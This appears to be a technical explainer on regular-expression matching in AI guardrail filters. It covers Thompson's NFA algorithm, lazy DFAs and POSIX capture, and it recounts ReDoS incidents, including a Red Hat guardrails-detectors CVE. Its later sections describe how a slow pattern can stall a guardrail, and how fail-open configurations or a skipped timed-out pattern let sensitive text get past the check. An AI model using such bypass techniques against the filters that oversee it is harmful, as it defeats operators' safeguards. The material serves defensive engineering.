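# Linear-time regular expression matching in AI guardrail filters: guaranteed cost and the limits of regular languages

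## What is a pattern filter, and what is a regular expression?

A guardrail is a check that software runs on the text going into or coming out of a language model, separately from the model. Some guardrails are machine-learning models trained to sort messages into safe and unsafe. A pattern filter is a much simpler kind of guardrail. The operator writes a pattern, such as three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits, and the software blocks, masks or flags any text that contains it. These patterns are usually regular expressions, a notation that began in the mathematical theory of automata in the 1950s and that most programming languages now include for searching text.

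Pattern filters are easy to read and always give the same answer for the same text. With the right algorithm, the time needed to check a text is also guaranteed to grow at most in proportion to its length, whatever the text contains. This matters because strangers write much of the text that a guardrail checks. With a different and very common algorithm, a short message can keep a processor busy for minutes or far longer, and an attacker can use this to stop the service. This attack is called regular expression denial of service, or ReDoS.

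### Where the filter sits

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library for putting checks around language models, is a convenient example because its documentation prints complete rules. The library's word for a check is a "rail". NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five places for one: on the user's input before the model runs, on documents that the system retrieves to help the model answer, on the course of the conversation, on calls to outside tools, and on the model's reply. The built-in regex check covers user input, retrieved text and replies. For user input, NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration* gives these two patterns, shown here without the extra backslashes that the configuration file needs:

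```
\b(password|secret|api[_-]?key)\b
\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}
```

The upper pattern matches the words "password" and "secret" and three spellings of "API key", in capitals or lower case. The lower one matches text in the format of a US social security number. When either pattern matches a user's message or the model's reply, the library returns "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" and stops processing. If a retrieved passage matches a retrieval pattern, the library drops that passage and passes the rest to the model. In each case it also logs which patterns matched.

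Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, the manual for a commercial product that includes the library, tests nearly the same rules. A question about the capital of France passes. "My SSN is 123-45-6789" and "Here is my password for the system" do not, although the second reveals no password. The rule matches the word "password", and the operator has to decide whether that word is a good enough sign of sensitive information. Because `\b` marks the edge of a word, "passwords" passes. So does "my_password", because NeMo's rules follow Python's regex syntax, which counts the underscore as part of a word.

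According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, Amazon's equivalent service lets the operator choose one of three actions for each pattern: block the whole message, mask the matching part with a label, or report the match and change nothing. Masking takes more work than blocking because the regex engine must find the position of every match, not just whether one exists.

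Tool calls are the least consistently covered of these places. A tool call is a request from the model to run another program, such as one that writes a file. Amazon's filter checks neither the arguments the model writes into a call nor the results that come back, so a customer's email address can pass through unmasked. TrueFoundry's *Regex Pattern Match Guardrail* applies patterns to tool calls. Red Hat offers guardrails at a gateway that all of an agent's tool calls pass through, but only as a preview that it advises against using in production.

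### Three operations

A regular expression describes a set of strings, a string being any finite sequence of characters. That set is the *language* of the expression, and the usual notation for the language of an expression E is L(E). The smallest expressions are single characters: the language of `a` contains the one string "a". Theory adds an expression ε for the empty string and another, ∅, for the set with nothing in it. Everything else comes from three operations, which Kumabe and Uezato (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Matching Problem of Regular Expressions with Backreferences*, define in the standard way:

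- **Concatenation** puts one expression after another. `ab` describes the single string "ab". In general L(EF) contains every string uv with u in L(E) and v in L(F).
- **Alternation** offers a choice. `password|secret` describes two strings, and L(E|F) is the union of L(E) and L(F).
- **Repetition**, the star, allows any number of copies, including none. `ab*` describes "a", "ab", "abb" and so on without end. L(E\*) contains every string that consists of zero or more pieces, each of them from L(E).

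The star applies before concatenation and concatenation before alternation, unless brackets dictate otherwise.

The NeMo patterns seem to use a good deal more than this, but most of the extra symbols are abbreviations. A character class such as `[_-]` is an alternation of single characters, `(_|-)`. A question mark makes something optional, so `x?` means `(x|ε)`, and `api[_-]?key` therefore describes exactly three strings: "apikey", "api_key" and "api-key". The plus sign means one or more, so `x+` is `xx*`. Numbers in braces are counted repetitions: `x{3}` is `xxx`, and `x{3,5}` is `xxx` followed by two optional copies of `x`. `\d` is an alternation of digits. It is a longer one than most people expect, since Python's *re*, the manual for that language's regex module, includes the decimal digits of every script in Unicode, but it is still finite. Ignoring case turns each letter into a small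 class. Written out, the social security rule is

```
\d\d\d-\d\d-\d\d\d\d
```

or eleven symbols in a row, with no star at all.

`\b` is the only element of the two rules not covered above, because it matches a position rather than a character. The theory still applies, since a program can find the edge of a word by checking only whether the characters on either side are word characters, which takes a fixed and very small amount of memory.

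A set of strings is a *regular language* if some regular expression describes it. Every finite set is regular, since a regular expression can list its members with `|` between them. Many infinite sets are regular too, but some are not. For example, no regular expression describes the set of all texts in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket, if brackets can be nested to any depth.

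### Finite automata

A regular expression defines a set of strings but not a procedure for testing whether a text belongs to it. For that, the theory uses a simple imaginary machine called a finite automaton. It has a fixed number of states, one of which is the start and some of which are *accepting*. The automaton reads the text once, one character at a time, and moves between states as it goes, with no memory beyond its current state. It accepts the text if it is in an accepting state when the text ends.

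In a *deterministic* finite automaton, or DFA, each state and character determine exactly one next state. For example, four states are enough to check whether a text contains two digits followed by a hyphen, which is a fragment of the social security rule.

| State | What has happened so far | Next, on a digit | Next, on a hyphen | Next, on anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | No digit immediately before | 1 | 0 | 0 |
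| 1 | One digit immediately before | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Two or more digits immediately before | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (accepting) | Pattern found | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On the text "123-" the machine goes from 0 to 1, to 2, stays in 2, and ends in 3.

A *nondeterministic* finite automaton, or NFA, may have several possible next states for the same character, or none. It accepts a text if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. An NFA for the same question can follow the pattern more directly. State 0 loops on every character, but on a digit the machine may instead move to state 1. From there a digit leads to state 2, and then a hyphen leads to state 3, the accepting state, which also loops on every character. If the machine leaves state 0 at the "1" of "123-", it reaches state 2 after the "2" but has no move for the "3", so that attempt fails. If it leaves at the "2" instead, it reaches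 state 3, so the NFA accepts the text.

No physical computer guesses correctly like this, but the NFA is useful because it is easy to build from an expression, with roughly one state for each symbol, and a program can simulate it efficiently. NFAs, DFAs and regular expressions all describe the same class of sets, the regular languages, although the DFA for a given set may need far more states than the NFA.

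### Searching a text, and what O(mn) means

The formal version of the problem is to decide whether the *whole* text belongs to L(E). Python's `fullmatch` does this, and it suits a form field that must contain a date and nothing else. A guardrail nearly always has to check whether a match occurs *anywhere* in the text, which is what Python's `search` does. For example, with a pattern for social security numbers, `search` finds the number in "My SSN is 123-45-6789", but `fullmatch` fails because the text contains other words.

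Searching a text for E is the same as asking whether the whole text matches "anything, then E, then anything", which is itself a regular expression and only slightly longer than E. Results about matching whole texts therefore also apply to searching. *Crate regex* on docs.rs, the manual for Rust's regex library, describes the library as doing nearly this, with an implicit "anything" at the front of every pattern. However, searching for E and matching the whole text against E can trigger a rule on different texts. NVIDIA's social security pattern has no `\b` at either end, so a search with it flags the part number 4123-45-67890, because 123-45-6789 appears inside it.

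Matching time depends on m, the length of the pattern with counted repetitions written out in full and a class like `\d` counted as one symbol, and n, the length of the text. A procedure takes O(mn) time, read "order m n", if, for some constant c, it never needs more than c × m × n steps. The constant depends on the program and the computer, but not on the pattern or the text. For the social security rule, m is 11, so m × n is 110,000 for a message of 10,000 characters and 220,000 for one twice as long. If the number of steps grew with n² instead, the corresponding figures would be 100 million and 400 million.

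O(mn) is an upper bound, and most searches finish well under it. The bound depends on the algorithm. Kumabe and Uezato give it for simulating an NFA, and according to docs.rs, it holds for each individual search with the Rust library. Given the same pattern and text, Python's own module has no such bound, because it tries one possibility at a time and goes back when one fails.

Real engines also accept patterns that go beyond the three operations. Programmers tend to say "regex" for anything an engine will take, and it is worth keeping that word apart from "regular expression" in the strict sense. Three additions matter most:

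- A *lookaround* sets a condition on the neighbouring text without including it in the match: `Isaac (?=Asimov)` finds "Isaac " only where "Asimov" follows.
- A *backreference* requires a repeat of whatever an earlier group matched: `(.+) \1` matches "the the".
- *Recursion* applies a pattern inside itself, and PHP's *Recursive patterns* uses it to match brackets nested to any depth.

The Rust library leaves out lookarounds and backreferences, because nobody knows how to provide them in general and keep the search efficient.

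### Who writes the pattern, and who writes the text

How reassuring the O(mn) bound is depends on who controls m and n. In most deployments, the operator writes the pattern and a stranger supplies the text. This is the *trusted-pattern setting*. NeMo's rules fit it because they are in a configuration file that users cannot edit. The text can also come from someone other than the user, since anyone who can publish a page that the system might retrieve can supply text to the retrieval rules. Because m is fixed in advance, the bound is proportional to n, and the operator can limit n by refusing long messages before the filter runs. The limit should be in characters or bytes rather than words. An example rail in Red Hat's manual rejects messages of more than 100 words, but it splits words at spaces, so a million characters without a space count as one word.

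In the *untrusted-pattern setting*, a stranger supplies the pattern as well as the text. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154* describes a recent case in guardrails-detectors, a component of the company's AI platform, whose detection interface accepted regular expressions from any caller. An attacker could send one that kept a worker process at full load indefinitely, which could halt everything that depended on the guardrail or let text get past it. MITRE's *Guardrails-detectors* (2026), the public record of the flaw, identifies `detector_params.regex` as the request field that carried the pattern. Red Hat rated the flaw moderate, at 6.5 out of 10. An attacker needed no password but did need access to a neighbouring network, because end users do not reach that interface directly.

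A linear-time engine would have prevented the backtracking in that case, but it would not by itself have made the interface safe. The attacker would still have chosen m, and a very short pattern can expand into a very long one. The documentation on docs.rs recommends that operators who must accept patterns from strangers start with small limits on both the pattern and the text, and raise them carefully.

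## How does an automaton match a pattern in time proportional to m × n?

The O(mn) bound comes from an algorithm that Ken Thompson published in 1968 and built into his version of the text editor QED. The algorithm first turns the pattern into an NFA, then reads the text once, keeping a list of every state the NFA could be in at that point. *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast* (Cox, 2007) implements it in under 400 lines of C, and the account below mostly follows that version.

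### Building the NFA

Apart from the accepting state, the NFA has two kinds of state. A *character state* has one outgoing arrow labeled with a character or a character class, and the machine can follow it only by reading a matching character. A *split state* has two unlabeled outgoing arrows, and the machine can follow either without reading anything.

The construction starts with the smallest parts of the pattern and works outwards. Each part becomes a fragment of an NFA, with one start state and at least one loose arrow that does not lead anywhere yet.

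- For a single character or class, the fragment is one character state, and its arrow is loose.
- For the concatenation `EF`, the program connects the loose arrows of E to the start of F. This needs no new state.
- For the alternation `E|F`, it adds a split state with one arrow to the start of E and one to the start of F. The loose arrows of both stay loose.
- For `E*`, it adds a split state with one arrow to the start of E and one loose arrow, and connects the loose arrows of E back to the split. The machine can then go round again or leave.
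- For `E?`, it adds the same split state but leaves the arrows of E loose, so there is no way back.

When the whole pattern is one fragment, the program connects the remaining loose arrows to an accepting state.

Every character, class and operator adds one state, while concatenation and brackets add none. A pattern of length m therefore gives at most m + 1 states. Some versions add a state to rejoin the branches of an alternation or to jump back at the end of a star, and need up to about 2m states. Cox (2009), in *Regular Expression Matching*, allows 40 instructions for a pattern of 20 characters. Either count is enough for the proof, which requires only that the number of states grows in proportion to m and that no state has more than two outgoing arrows.

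NVIDIA's rule for passwords and keys contains the part `api[_-]?key`. This part has length 8 (six letters, one character class and one question mark), so its NFA has nine states.

| State | Outgoing arrows |
|---|---|
| 1 (start) | "a" to 2 |
| 2 | "p" to 3 |
| 3 | "i" to 4 |
| 4 (split) | no label, to 5 and to 6 |
| 5 | "_" or "-" to 6 |
| 6 | "k" to 7 |
| 7 | "e" to 8 |
| 8 | "y" to 9 |
| 9 (accepting) | none |

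### Following every path at once

At state 4 the machine can go to 5 or 6, and the text so far does not show which is right, so Thompson's program follows both. It keeps an *active set* of every state the NFA could have reached, and for each new character it works out the next active set from the current one. The program immediately replaces any split state in the set with the states its arrows lead to.

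In a search, a match can begin at any character. The program could run the machine again from every position, but that would take up to n passes. Instead, it puts the start state back into the active set after every character. A new attempt begins there while the older ones continue, all within the same pass. This is what happens on the text "an api-key":

| Character read | Effect | Active set afterwards |
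|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | The first attempt begins | 1 |
| a | 1 leads to 2 | 1, 2 |
| n | No arrow fits, so the attempt at 2 ends | 1 |
| space | No arrow fits | 1 |
| a | 1 leads to 2 | 1, 2 |
| p | 2 leads to 3 | 1, 3 |
| i | 3 leads to 4, which splits into 5 and 6 | 1, 5, 6 |
| - | 5 leads to 6, and the path that skipped the separator ends | 1, 6 |
| k | 6 leads to 7 | 1, 7 |
| e | 7 leads to 8 | 1, 8 |
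| y | 8 leads to 9, the accepting state | 1, 9 |

In this example, only one older attempt is ever under way. With the pattern `\d+-` and the text "12345678", every digit begins an attempt and none fails, so eight are under way by the end. They occupy only two states, one that needs another digit and one that needs a hyphen. The possible next steps depend only on the state and the rest of the text, so the program keeps one entry for all attempts in the same state.

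The complete NVIDIA rule has a `\b` on either side, and Cox notes that the program must read one more character before it can confirm a word boundary.

### The algorithm and its cost

In pseudocode, with the restart included, the search looks like this:

```
search(text):
    step = 0
    mark[s] = -1 for every state s
    current = empty list
    add(start, current)
    for each character c in text:
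        if mark[accept] == step: return MATCH
        step = step + 1
        next = empty list
        for each state s in current:
            if s has an arrow whose label includes c:
                add(target of that arrow, next)
        add(start, next)          # a new attempt begins here
        current = next
    if mark[accept] == step: return MATCH
    return NO MATCH

add(s, list):
    if mark[s] == step: return    # already in the set
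    mark[s] = step
    if s is a split state:
        add(first target of s, list)
        add(second target of s, list)
    else:
        append s to list
```

The answer is right because the active set always holds exactly the states that the NFA could have reached from some starting point in the text. This is true before the first character. At each character, the program follows every arrow that fits and then adds a new starting point, so a set that was correct before the character is still correct after it. The accepting state is therefore in the set exactly when some stretch of text ending at the current position matches the pattern.

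The running time depends on the number of calls to `add`, each of which does a fixed amount of work. For each character, the program makes one call to begin the new attempt, and every other call follows an arrow. The marks ensure that each state enters the set at most once per character, however many attempts lead to it, so the program follows each arrow at most once per character. The accepting state has no arrows, and the other states, at most m of them, have at most two each. The program therefore makes at most 2m + 1 calls per character, so it takes O(m) time for one character and O(mn) for the whole text. Building the NFA adds only O(m).

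The automaton for `api[_-]?key` has nine arrows, so the program makes at most ten calls per character, or about 100,000 for any message of 10,000 characters.

The program also needs little memory, because it stores only two lists and one mark per state, and their size does not depend on the length of the text. A backtracking program could also run in O(mn) time by recording every combination of state and text position it tried, but that record would be far larger. For a 20-character pattern and a megabyte of text, Cox puts it at up to 40 million combinations, while Thompson's method never lists more than 40 states. The Rust library uses such a backtracker only when the pattern and the text are small, because it is then about twice as fast.

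### Cox's timings

The best-known demonstration of the difference is a benchmark from January 2007 that matches n copies of `a?` followed by n copies of `a` against a text of n "a"s. For n = 3, the pattern is `a?a?a?aaa` and the text is "aaa". They match only if every `a?` matches nothing. A backtracking engine first tries to match each `a?` to an "a", and goes through up to 2^n combinations before it finds the right one. The NFA has the same 2^n paths but only about 3n states.

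Cox found that Perl took over 60 seconds on a text of 29 characters, while a C version of Thompson's algorithm took 20 microseconds. At 100 characters, Thompson's algorithm took less than 200 microseconds, and Perl was projected to take more than 10^15 years. Like Perl, Python and Ruby backtracked. PCRE, the regex library that PHP uses, stopped giving the right answer at 23 characters because it reached its step limit. In a filter, such a failure could let forbidden text through.

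These figures come from software that is almost twenty years old and an artificial pattern, but they still show that the slow method was not the older one. According to Cox, the early Unix tools `ed` and `grep` did backtrack, which was reasonable because their patterns had no alternation or brackets. Later Unix tools used automata. But the library that spread most widely, written by Henry Spencer, used backtracking and became the basis for the engines in Perl, PCRE and Python. Spencer warned users in the documentation that it could be slow.

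### Storing the sets: DFAs and lazy DFAs

The trace of "an api-key" went through eight different active sets, which are the only ones possible for that pattern. A program could therefore compute all eight in advance, along with the set that follows each one for every possible character. The result is a DFA in which each state stands for a set of NFA states, a construction that Michael Rabin and Dana Scott published in 1959. Reading a character then takes one table lookup, so a search takes O(n) time whatever the length of the pattern.

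The number of state sets can be exponential in m. Counted repetition is a common cause. For example, the NFA for `[01]*1[01]{N}` has about N states, and the DFA has about 2^N. Building the whole DFA before searching can therefore take far longer than the search it was meant to speed up.

Google's regex library RE2 and the Rust library build only the parts of the DFA they need. *Regex engine internals as a library* explains this method, called a *lazy DFA*. For each character, the engine looks for the next set of NFA states in a cache. If the set is missing, the engine computes it with one step of the NFA simulation, in O(m) time, and stores it. When the cache reaches its memory limit, the engine empties it and continues. The engine creates at most one new DFA state per character, so matching still takes O(mn) time in the worst case, with a fixed amount of memory. On most texts, the same few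 sets recur, so nearly every character takes only one lookup.

The person who writes the text can partly influence which case applies. If the cache fills up too often, the Rust library abandons the lazy DFA and usually runs the NFA simulation directly. It must also abandon the lazy DFA when a pattern contains `\b` and the text contains anything outside ASCII, the set of 128 characters that covers English. With NVIDIA's password rule, one emoji in a message could trigger this switch. Either switch slows the search by some factor, but the replacement engines are also O(mn).

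Some other shortcuts would break the bound without a safeguard. If a pattern ends in a fixed string, an engine can search for that string first and then scan backwards to check the rest. *Regex engine internals as a library* gives the example of searching for `[A-Z].*bcdefghijklmnopq` in a text that repeats "bcdefghijklmnopq". Each repetition is a candidate for the end of a match, and the engine scans from each one back to the beginning of the text, which takes O(mn²) time in total. The Rust library prevents this by abandoning the shortcut as soon as a backward scan would pass the end of the previous candidate.

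### Many rules in one automaton

Guardrails usually have several rules. To check them together, a program builds an NFA for each rule and adds split states that lead from a common start to all of them. Each rule keeps its own accepting state, so the program can tell which rule matched. The m in the bound is then the combined length of the rules. For example, a hundred rules of 11 symbols each, the length of the social security rule, give m = 1,100.

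With direct simulation, this saves little compared with running the rules one after another, since the total number of states is about the same. The lazy DFA gains much more because one lookup per character advances every rule at once. But a large collection of rules can produce many more sets of states, which fill the cache faster.

The Rust library's `RegexSet` reports which rules match somewhere in a text but not the positions of the matches, so it is enough for blocking but not for masking. Developers who need the positions for several rules at once can get them from `regex-automata`, the lower-level library that `RegexSet` is built on.

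### Tracking capture groups

Operators sometimes mask only part of a match. To leave the last four digits of a social security number visible, an operator could write `(\d{3}-\d{2})-\d{4}` and mask only what the brackets match. The bracketed part is a *capture group*, and the engine has to report where its match begins and ends.

Rob Pike worked out how to do this in the early 1980s for another text editor, sam. Each entry in the active set carries a short list of positions. When an attempt passes an opening or closing bracket, the program writes the current position into that attempt's list. Two attempts can now reach the same state with different lists, but the program can still discard one of them because, as Cox points out, the saved positions don't affect what an attempt can match from then on.

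Which attempt the engine discards affects the positions it reports. If the program always follows the preferred arrow of a split first and keeps whichever attempt arrives first, it reports the same groups as a backtracking engine. With g groups, each list has 2g positions, so copying the lists can raise the time per character from O(m) to O(gm). The Rust library limits this extra work by finding the whole match with the lazy DFA, when it can, and then tracking groups only within that match.

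Perl and the engines that follow it take the first alternative that works, whereas POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, requires the longest. The pattern `(a|aa)*` matches the text "aa" under both rules, but Perl runs the loop twice and reports the second "a" as the group, while a POSIX engine runs it once and reports "aa". A rule that masks a group can therefore hide different text in different engines.

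The POSIX choice is harder to compute because the length of an outer group takes priority over the lengths of the groups inside it, so the right choice at the beginning can depend on how much text follows. In the pattern `((aa|a)(aa)?)a?`, the outer group should be as long as possible. On "aa" and "aaaa", `(aa|a)` has to match "aa", but on "aaa" it has to match just "a" so that `(aa)?` can match the other two letters.

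Earlier algorithms for finding the POSIX match and the positions of all its groups could take time proportional to m² or worse for each character. In November 2026, Uezato (2026) proved in *Product-Linear POSIX Parsing* that O(mn) is enough, which had been an open question since the rules were standardised in 1992. The algorithm reads the text backwards and stores, for each state, only the best way to complete the match from there, because the best way to continue does not depend on how the attempt reached that state.

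To compare two continuations, the algorithm compares lists of the positions where the currently open parts of the pattern will end. These lists can have as many as m entries, so comparing them one entry at a time would be too slow. Because the scan runs backwards, the only position added at each step is smaller than every position already in the lists. Uezato uses this to arrange the lists in a tree where each comparison takes constant time. A match of length ℓ needs O(m + ℓ) memory. The theorem covers a single search. It does not allow backreferences, and counted repetitions must be written out in full.

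### Could another algorithm be much faster?

Researchers have improved on O(mn) only slightly. The fastest general algorithm cited in *Which Regular Expression Patterns are Hard to Match?* (Backurs and Indyk, 2015) takes roughly mn/(log n)^1.5 steps. The paper proves that a substantially faster one, running in O((mn)^(1−δ)) time for some constant δ > 0, cannot exist if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true.

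That hypothesis is about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for v variables makes a logical formula true. Trying every choice takes about 2^v steps. In k-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, each involving at most k variables. The hypothesis is that no method does much better than trying every choice once k is large. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)v) steps. The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis is the weaker claim that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

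Both hypotheses were shown to be false in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, one day apart, released algorithms that take less than exponential time, with formal versions for the proof checker Lean. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the ordinary hypothesis, and therefore also the strong one, which implies it. The results have no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. But the results remove the assumption behind every lower bound that depends on either hypothesis, including the one by Backurs and Indyk as they stated it.

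Much of Backurs and Indyk's argument still holds because it has a separate middle step, the *orthogonal vectors problem*. Given two collections of lists of zeros and ones, all of length d, the problem is to decide whether some list in the first collection and some list in the second never have a 1 in the same place. The obvious method compares all M × N pairs, where M and N are the numbers of lists in the two collections. Backurs and Indyk showed that regular expression matching can solve this problem.

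One of their constructions is short enough to do by hand. Let the first collection be 101 and 110, and the second 011 and 010. In the first collection, replace each 1 with `0` and each 0 with `[01]`, and join the results with `|`. Write the second collection out as it is, with a 2 between the lists:

```
pattern:  0[01]0|00[01]
text:     0112010
```

Where a list in the first collection has a 1, the pattern requires a 0 in the text, and where it has a 0, the pattern matches either digit. A match therefore exists exactly when some pair of lists, one from each collection, never has a 1 in the same position. Here the first alternative matches "010" at the end of the text, so the pair is 101 and 010. The pattern's length is proportional to Md and the text's to Nd, so a matching algorithm much faster than mn would solve the orthogonal vectors problem much faster than comparing every pair.

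The *Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* is that no such algorithm exists unless the lists are very short. Nogami, Nakamura and Terauchi (2026), in *Hardness of Regular Expression Matching with Extensions*, use it for their own lower bounds and note that it follows from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. The conjecture does not imply the hypothesis, so it can be true even though the hypothesis is false, and Uezato was still treating the conjecture as an open assumption in November 2026. But the case for it is weaker than it was, because it now relies mainly on many failed attempts to find a faster algorithm. Kumabe and Uezato also cite a separate conjecture, the NFA Acceptance Hypothesis, that simulating an NFA cannot be made much faster. It concerns NFAs with very many arrows, so it is less relevant to Thompson's, which have at most two per state.

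None of this affects the O(mn) guarantee, because its proof doesn't depend on a conjecture. The lower bound applies to the hardest patterns, and many guardrail rules are easier. For a list of plain words, Backurs and Indyk cite an algorithm that takes O(m + n) time. For a single sequence of characters and character classes, such as the social security rule, they cite one that takes O(n log² m). The hard pattern in the example combines these forms in a list of alternatives that contain classes, with no star. A long collection of rules for identity and account numbers can have the same form.

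## Why do filters on backtracking engines have no such bound?

Thompson's program stays within O(mn) because it merges all attempts that have reached the same state. A backtracking engine follows one attempt at a time and never merges them. At each choice in the pattern, it takes the preferred option and saves its place. If the attempt fails, the engine returns to the most recent choice with an untried option and continues from there. It reports no match only after every option has failed. Before then, it can reach the same state at the same point in the text billions of times, repeating the work that follows each time.

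### One path at a time

The standard example is `(a+)+$`, which matches one or more groups of one or more "a"s at the end of the text. The outer plus is redundant, since `a+$` matches the same texts, but it gives the engine many ways to divide the same letters into groups. The text "aaa!" does not match, because an exclamation mark follows the "a"s. To establish this, the engine tests `$` after every possible division:

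| Test of `$` | Groups so far | Next character |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aaa | ! |
| 2 | aa, a | ! |
| 3 | aa | a |
| 4 | a, aa | ! |
| 5 | a, a, a | ! |
| 6 | a, a | a |
| 7 | a | a |

The inner `a+` first matches all three letters, and test 1 fails at the exclamation mark. The engine then backtracks so that `a+` matches only two letters. The outer plus starts a second group with the third letter, and test 2 fails at the same place. After test 7, the engine starts again from the second "a" and then from the third, which adds four more tests.

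Tests 1, 2, 4 and 5 cover the four ways to split the whole run, which Thompson's program would store as a single entry. A run of n "a"s has n − 1 gaps between letters, and each gap may or may not separate two groups, so there are 2^(n−1) ways to split the run, or about 537 million for n = 30. The engine also tries groups that stop before the end of the run and starts again from later letters, so it runs about four times as many tests as there are splits. Each further "a" doubles the work. At 100 million splits a second, a run of 30 takes about five seconds, a run of 40 about an hour and a half, and a run of 50 more than two months.

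The text "aaa" without the exclamation mark matches at the first test. Slow texts are usually near matches, so an operator who tries a new rule on ordinary examples may never notice the problem.

The pattern determines how fast matching time grows with input length. *SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on ReDoS, contrasts `(aa*)*`, whose nested loops make the time exponential, with `a*a*`, whose adjacent loops make it quadratic.

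### Quadratic time at Stack Overflow and Cloudflare

Quadratic growth sounds mild by comparison, but it took the programming site Stack Overflow offline for 34 minutes in July 2016. The site used this regex to trim spaces from the ends of lines (`\u200c` is an invisible character):

```
^[\s\u200c]+|[\s\u200c]+$
```

ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016) reproduces the company's explanation. Someone had posted a question containing about 20,000 consecutive spaces followed by other text. The engine began at the first space, read all 20,000, and found that the line did not end there. It then began at the second space and read 19,999, and so on. This took 20,000 + 19,999 + … + 1, or about 200 million, checks, whereas an automaton would have needed a few steps per space.

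The post appeared on the home page, so every visit to that page repeated the search. The site's load balancer, which distributes visitors among servers, also used the home page to test whether a server was healthy. The load balancer removed the slow servers from service, and the whole site went down. The developers replaced the regex with string-handling code.

Cloudflare's outage of 2 July 2019 is closer to the guardrail case, because the slow pattern was in a filter. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large number of websites, and its firewall checks requests against thousands of rules. An engineer added a rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in a web page:

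```
(?:(?:\"|'|\]|\}|\\|\d|(?:nan|infinity|true|false|null|undefined|symbol|math)|\`|\-|\+)+[)]*;?((?:\s|-|~|!|{}|\|\||\+)*.*(?:.*=.*)))
```

*Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) traces the backtracking to the end of the rule, which amounts to `.*.*=.*`. The first `.*` matches the whole text, then backs off one character at a time. Each time, the second `.*` matches the characters the first has released and backs off in the same way, while the engine looks for an equals sign. Matching "x=x" takes 23 steps, and matching "x=" followed by 20 "x"s takes 555. On 20 "x"s with no equals sign, the engine needs 4,067 steps to find that there is no match.

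In that last case, the engine looks for the equals sign once for every combination of a starting point, an end for the first `.*` and an end for the second, so the work grows with n³. There are 1,771 combinations for 20 characters and about 168 million for 1,000.

Cloudflare's processors reached nearly 100% load worldwide, and the company lost 80% of its traffic. The outage lasted 27 minutes. Cloudflare had deployed the rule in a trial mode that only records matches, but the engine still had to run it. The company's tests had checked which requests the rule caught but had not measured processor time. Weeks earlier, engineers trying to reduce the firewall's processor use had mistakenly removed a protection against runaway patterns.

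Cloudflare staff ended the outage by switching the firewall off everywhere. Traffic returned within two minutes, but websites went without the firewall's rules for about 45 minutes, until the company had a fix. Cloudflare then inspected all 3,868 rules by hand and decided to move to RE2 or the Rust engine.

### Four requests to a guardrail

No attacker was involved in either outage. In the guardrails-detectors flaw, CVE-2026-15154, an attacker could have chosen both the pattern and the text.

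The FMS Guardrails Orchestrator is an open-source server that sends a model's input and output to separate checking programs called detectors. The flawed component is a detector that offers ready-made patterns for personal data such as email addresses. It also accepts custom patterns, a feature listed in TrustyAI's *Detector Algorithms for the FMS Guardrails Orchestrator*. According to Red Hat's *Bug 2498188 (CVE-2026-15154)* (2026), the detector compared each entry in a request's `detector_params.regex` list with the names of its ready-made rules. If an entry was not one of those names, the detector passed it unchanged to Python's `re.finditer`, with no limit on running time or on the length of the pattern or text.

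The example in the bug report runs the pattern `(a+)+$` on a few dozen "a"s followed by an exclamation mark. The standard installation starts four workers, so four such requests at once occupy all of them and the detector stops responding to everyone.

The effect then depends on how the operator has configured the orchestrator. If it *fails closed*, it blocks any text that it cannot check, so nobody can use the model until someone restarts the detector. If it *fails open*, the model keeps working without that guardrail, and the attacker can send whatever the detector would have stopped. Red Hat's severity score reflects only the first outcome, since Red Hat rated the impact on availability as high and the impact on integrity as none.

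Red Hat found the flaw in an internal security audit it calls "Project Glasswing (Mythos)". Mythos is a restricted Anthropic model that security organisations can apply to use. The audit team reported the flaw on 26 June 2026, and Red Hat made it public on 8 July. The vulnerable code had never been in a numbered release of the open-source project, but Red Hat built its product from the development version.

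Red Hat at first listed the fix as deferred. On 11 August it released a corrected version of the affected product, OpenShift AI 2.25, with *RHSA-2026:53261* (2026), and it has since corrected versions 3.3 and 3.4. Red Hat's public record of the flaw identifies the corrected code but does not describe the change, so it is unclear whether the detector now uses a time limit, a different engine or no custom patterns at all. When the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attack that had used it.

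Other software for language models has had similar faults. CVE-2025-48887 affected vLLM, a widely used open-source server for running models. vLLM used a regex with nested repetitions to recognise tool calls in a model's output, which a user can influence through the prompt. Version 0.9.0 fixed the fault. CVE-2026-40319 affected Giskard, a library for testing AI systems. Vulners' *Giskard has a Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS) in RegexMatching Check* describes a check that passed a user's pattern to Python's `re.search` with no time limit or validation.

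### What a timeout guarantees

The most common defence is to stop any match that takes too long. A timeout guarantees that the call ends, but it can end without determining whether the text contains a match, and the sender has still used the full allowance of processor time.

Some backtracking engines, including Python's built-in regex module and Java's, have no timeout. Groovy's *Class RegexGuard* documents a workaround for programs that run on Java. The workaround wraps the text in an object that periodically checks the clock as the engine reads characters. A backtracking engine keeps rereading the same characters, so it soon triggers the check.

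Presidio, an open-source library that finds and masks personal data, added a timeout in March 2026. Presidio's *Add configurable timeouts to regex execution (default 60 seconds)* (2026) makes the library stop a search after a minute unless the operator sets another limit. This prevents a permanent hang, but a minute is long for a service that checks live messages. If a deployment had four workers and one vulnerable pattern, four slow messages a minute would keep all the workers busy.

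When the limit is reached, Presidio logs the event and skips the pattern, so that check fails open. If the pattern is vulnerable, someone can get an account number past it by adding a slow-to-match string to the same message. Presidio will then leave the number unmasked unless another pattern finds it.

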